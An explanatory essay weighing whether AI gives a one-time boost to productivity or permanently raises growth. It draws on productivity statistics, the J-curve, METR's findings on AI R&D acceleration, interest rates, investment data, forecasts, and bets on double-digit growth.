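Electric light raised productivity growth while homes and factories were installing it, and the boost ended once nearly everyone had it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of a technology that raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. The paper contrasts it with the dynamo, which kept improving and led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which made research more productive. Both had longer-lasting effects on growth. All three technologies raise productivity growth at first, so it is hard to tell from early data which kind AI is.

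### Output per hour

Official quarterly statistics track labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Once firms had adopted AI, productivity growth would fall back if AI had only raised output once, but would stay high if AI had made output grow faster for good.

American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is a rise of about 0.9 percent within the quarter, and single quarters are erratic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports the increase over the year to that quarter, which is close to the average since the late 1940s.

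Economists at the Federal Reserve doubt that AI explains much of the recent improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far and that the pickup in growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues expect large and persistent effects eventually. They did most of their analysis in June, before the latest figures.

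AI's contribution to GDP is easier to see, but most of it comes from construction and equipment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent rise in American GDP over the year to the end of 2025. A new data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever uses it. Spending on data centres also has to keep rising to add to growth. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that for this reason GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution, while missing some of its wider benefits.

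The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a different explanation for weak early figures in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They argue that a major new technology requires investment that statistics mostly miss, such as retraining staff and reorganising work. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes 5 of them off their usual jobs to redesign its work around AI. Output falls by 5 percent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls. When the five return and the new methods make everyone 10 percent more productive, output rises from 95 to 110 percent of its original level. The statistics then show a productivity gain of 16 percent, more than the actual 10 percent. In a Kent Clark Center poll, Syverson made the same prediction for AI, saying that early figures would probably understate the gains and later ones overstate them.

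If the J-curve is right, weak productivity figures today are poor evidence against AI. But a later rebound would do little to show that AI had permanently raised growth, because part of it would come from investments firms had already made. The J-curve is also hard to test early, since a useless technology and a slow but valuable one can both produce disappointing data.

Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Robert Gordon, an economist known for his pessimism about growth. Brynjolfsson wins if US nonfarm productivity growth averages more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029. Productivity grew 2.1 percent in the latest year, which helps him. However, a win would not show that AI was responsible, and the bet ends too soon to distinguish a one-time rise in output from permanently faster growth.

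### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) what an economy should look like if computing were about to make growth accelerate without limit. He looked for those signs in several kinds of data.

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. He found that productivity growth was not speeding up. Capital's share of income, which would rise towards 100 percent if machines could easily replace people, had been rising, but far too slowly to suggest a singularity within decades. A one-time gain in output could also raise capital's share for a while, so a rise is stronger evidence of lasting faster growth if it continues and productivity growth speeds up too.

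His data predate the AI boom, but productivity growth of 2.1 percent would still fail the first test. Investment has changed much more. Wachter and Wachter calculate that spending by five large technology firms, mostly on AI infrastructure, equaled 3.3 percent of American private investment in buildings, equipment and software in 2022, and they project almost 14 percent for 2026. Either the start of explosive growth or a temporary construction boom would produce a rise like this.

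### AI research on AI

If AI raises growth through research, the effect should appear first where researchers use AI most. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The staff concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guesses AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

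The main measurement is an index that combines many tests of AI ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

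The speed-up from a single increase in research effort would fade especially quickly in AI software. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If software ideas get harder to find at a β of 1, a one-time doubling of effort would double the pace of progress at first, but after a year the pace would be only 1.2 times the old one. If the pace stays doubled for longer, that suggests effective research effort is still growing unusually fast. The comparison is rough, since test scores don't measure efficiency directly and extra computing power raises them too. Still, whether the speed-up lasts will be better evidence of a growth effect than its current size.

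Tom Davidson, whose models of explosive growth depend on this feedback, treats METR's finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he argues that a doubled pace rules out the tightest bottlenecks some economists have proposed, because extra research labour has already helped so much. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck later. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has so far seen no such bottleneck and no strong diminishing returns.

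In a pilot experiment, METR gave people eight working hours to make a program for training a model run faster, a research task with an easily measured result. Each person had help from one of two versions of Claude. Those with the newer version, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026).

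Models do worse when success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing what to study could remain a bottleneck even after AI does most of the programming. Ordinary work also seems harder than benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares projections from METR's measurements with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks that AI is projected to complete 80 percent of the time are 33 times as long as OpenAI found and 41 times as long as Google found.

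### Interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Firms that expect a boom also want to borrow in order to invest. Both should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A standard formula for the effect on households is

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption

Here γ measures how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With impatience at 1 percent and γ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent implies 11 percent.

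In principle, long-term bond rates could show which of the two effects investors expect. Investors who expected a ten-year boom followed by normal growth would demand high rates only for the first decade, while those who expected a growth effect would demand high rates for later years too.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). They added that a serious risk of human extinction should also raise rates, because people would have less reason to save for a future they might not see. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years.

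The main objection is that the simple formula ignores risk. If AI might bring enormous growth or very little, cautious people will pay more for a bond that is certain to pay out, which lowers its interest rate. Wachter and Wachter find that this effect almost cancels the rise in rates that faster growth would cause. In their model, a large AI boom raises the safe rate by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. A change in the safe rate that small would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. Low rates on safe bonds are therefore weaker evidence against fast growth than the simple formula implies.

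### What AI investment implies

Wachter and Wachter also use investment to infer what technology firms expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. In their model, a firm keeps buying equipment until the last dollar spent only pays for itself. If its equipment becomes twice as productive, the firm wants twice as much of it, so the productivity gain needed to justify the spending surge can be calculated from the surge's size. By this reasoning, productivity in the AI sector has to rise by a factor of about 2.7.

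That jump alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If both happen, the extra growth by 2030 is 58 points according to the paper's abstract, or about 40 according to its introduction. Spread over four years, 5 to 58 points is between 1 and 12 points of extra growth a year.

Each jump raises output once, so growth stays high only if more jumps follow. Wachter and Wachter infer from stock prices that the chance of a further jump after 2030 is about 4 percent a year. In their most extreme scenario, output is on average 200 percent higher by 2050. That implies 3 or 4 percentage points of extra growth a year after 2030, down from roughly 9 to 12 before. Even in this case, most of the acceleration is temporary, although growth stays well above its old rate.

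The estimate is only as reliable as the firms' judgment. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s, and much of it never paid off. AI investment will reach about 2.4 percent of GDP in 2026. The figures show what would have to happen for today's investment to break even, but they are not evidence that it will happen.

### Institutional forecasts

Public institutions and banks mostly forecast temporary gains or gains over a fixed period only. The table uses figures that Cunningham collected in November 2025 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff and Goldman Sachs.

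| Forecaster | Where and when | Boost from AI | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton (2025) | US, to 2075 | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 | Fades after a peak of 0.2 points a year in 2032 |
| OECD (2025) | US and UK, ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | No forecast beyond the decade |
| IMF staff (2025) | Europe, five years | About 1% in total | No forecast beyond five years |
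| Goldman Sachs (2023) | US, ten years after wide adoption | Just under 1.5 points a year | A rise in level of about 15%, spread over the decade |

The OECD and Goldman Sachs figures are for labour productivity, while the IMF staff's figure is for TFP. In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office projected American productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year, so Goldman Sachs's boost would nearly double that rate for a decade.

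The Penn Wharton and IMF staff forecasts both assume, as Acemoglu does, that firms will find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of the tasks exposed to AI. The IMF researchers stopped at five years because the method can't capture deeper changes to the economy. Because these forecasts share assumptions and mostly leave out the ways AI could have a lasting effect on growth, their agreement is weak evidence that it won't have one.

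### What experts expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups about the American economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was that GDP would grow 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private firms typically forecast 2.0 percent for the medium term and 1.7 percent for the long term.

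The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, also asked the 69 economists about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On average, they gave it a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast under that scenario was 3.5 percent growth by 2050. The economy would then be about 25 percent larger in 2050 than with 2.5 percent growth. An extra percentage point of growth two decades after such AI arrived would look more like a growth effect than a quick rise in the level of output, but it is far below explosive growth. The economists were very unsure, with ranges for growth in 2050 running from 1 to 7 percent.

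The experts disagree about the long run mostly because they have different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and only slightly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Some economists expected slow adoption or shortages of energy and chips, while the most optimistic respondents expected scientific breakthroughs. News of better models might therefore change their growth forecasts less than one would expect. The survey closed in February 2026, months before METR reported its findings from Anthropic.

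### Predictions of double-digit growth

Leaders of AI companies expect much faster growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) responds that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. It suggests 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, while stressing that any such number is very uncertain.

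They advise people to start with the level of income they expect and then work out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7 percent a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. An economy growing at Amodei's 10 to 15 percent would be between four and eight times as large after fifteen years.

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. They argue that it would require five assumptions to hold together:

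1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates. Otherwise, spending shifts to work that still needs people or to scarce physical resources.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

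The first two objections are the strongest, because slow adoption and low substitution between tasks could each hold growth down even if AI were extremely capable. The fifth concerns explosive technological progress, which seems unnecessary for a short boom. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 even though faster research contributes almost nothing. Explosive progress matters more for whether such growth could continue.

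Moll has also bet against a boom. The philosopher William MacAskill will pay him $10,000 if American GDP per person doesn't rise by 15 percent within any one-year period by the end of 2033. If it does, Moll will give $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice. MacAskill breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which compare output with its highest level up to a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill wins as soon as one quarter meets the test, even if growth then falls back to 2 percent.
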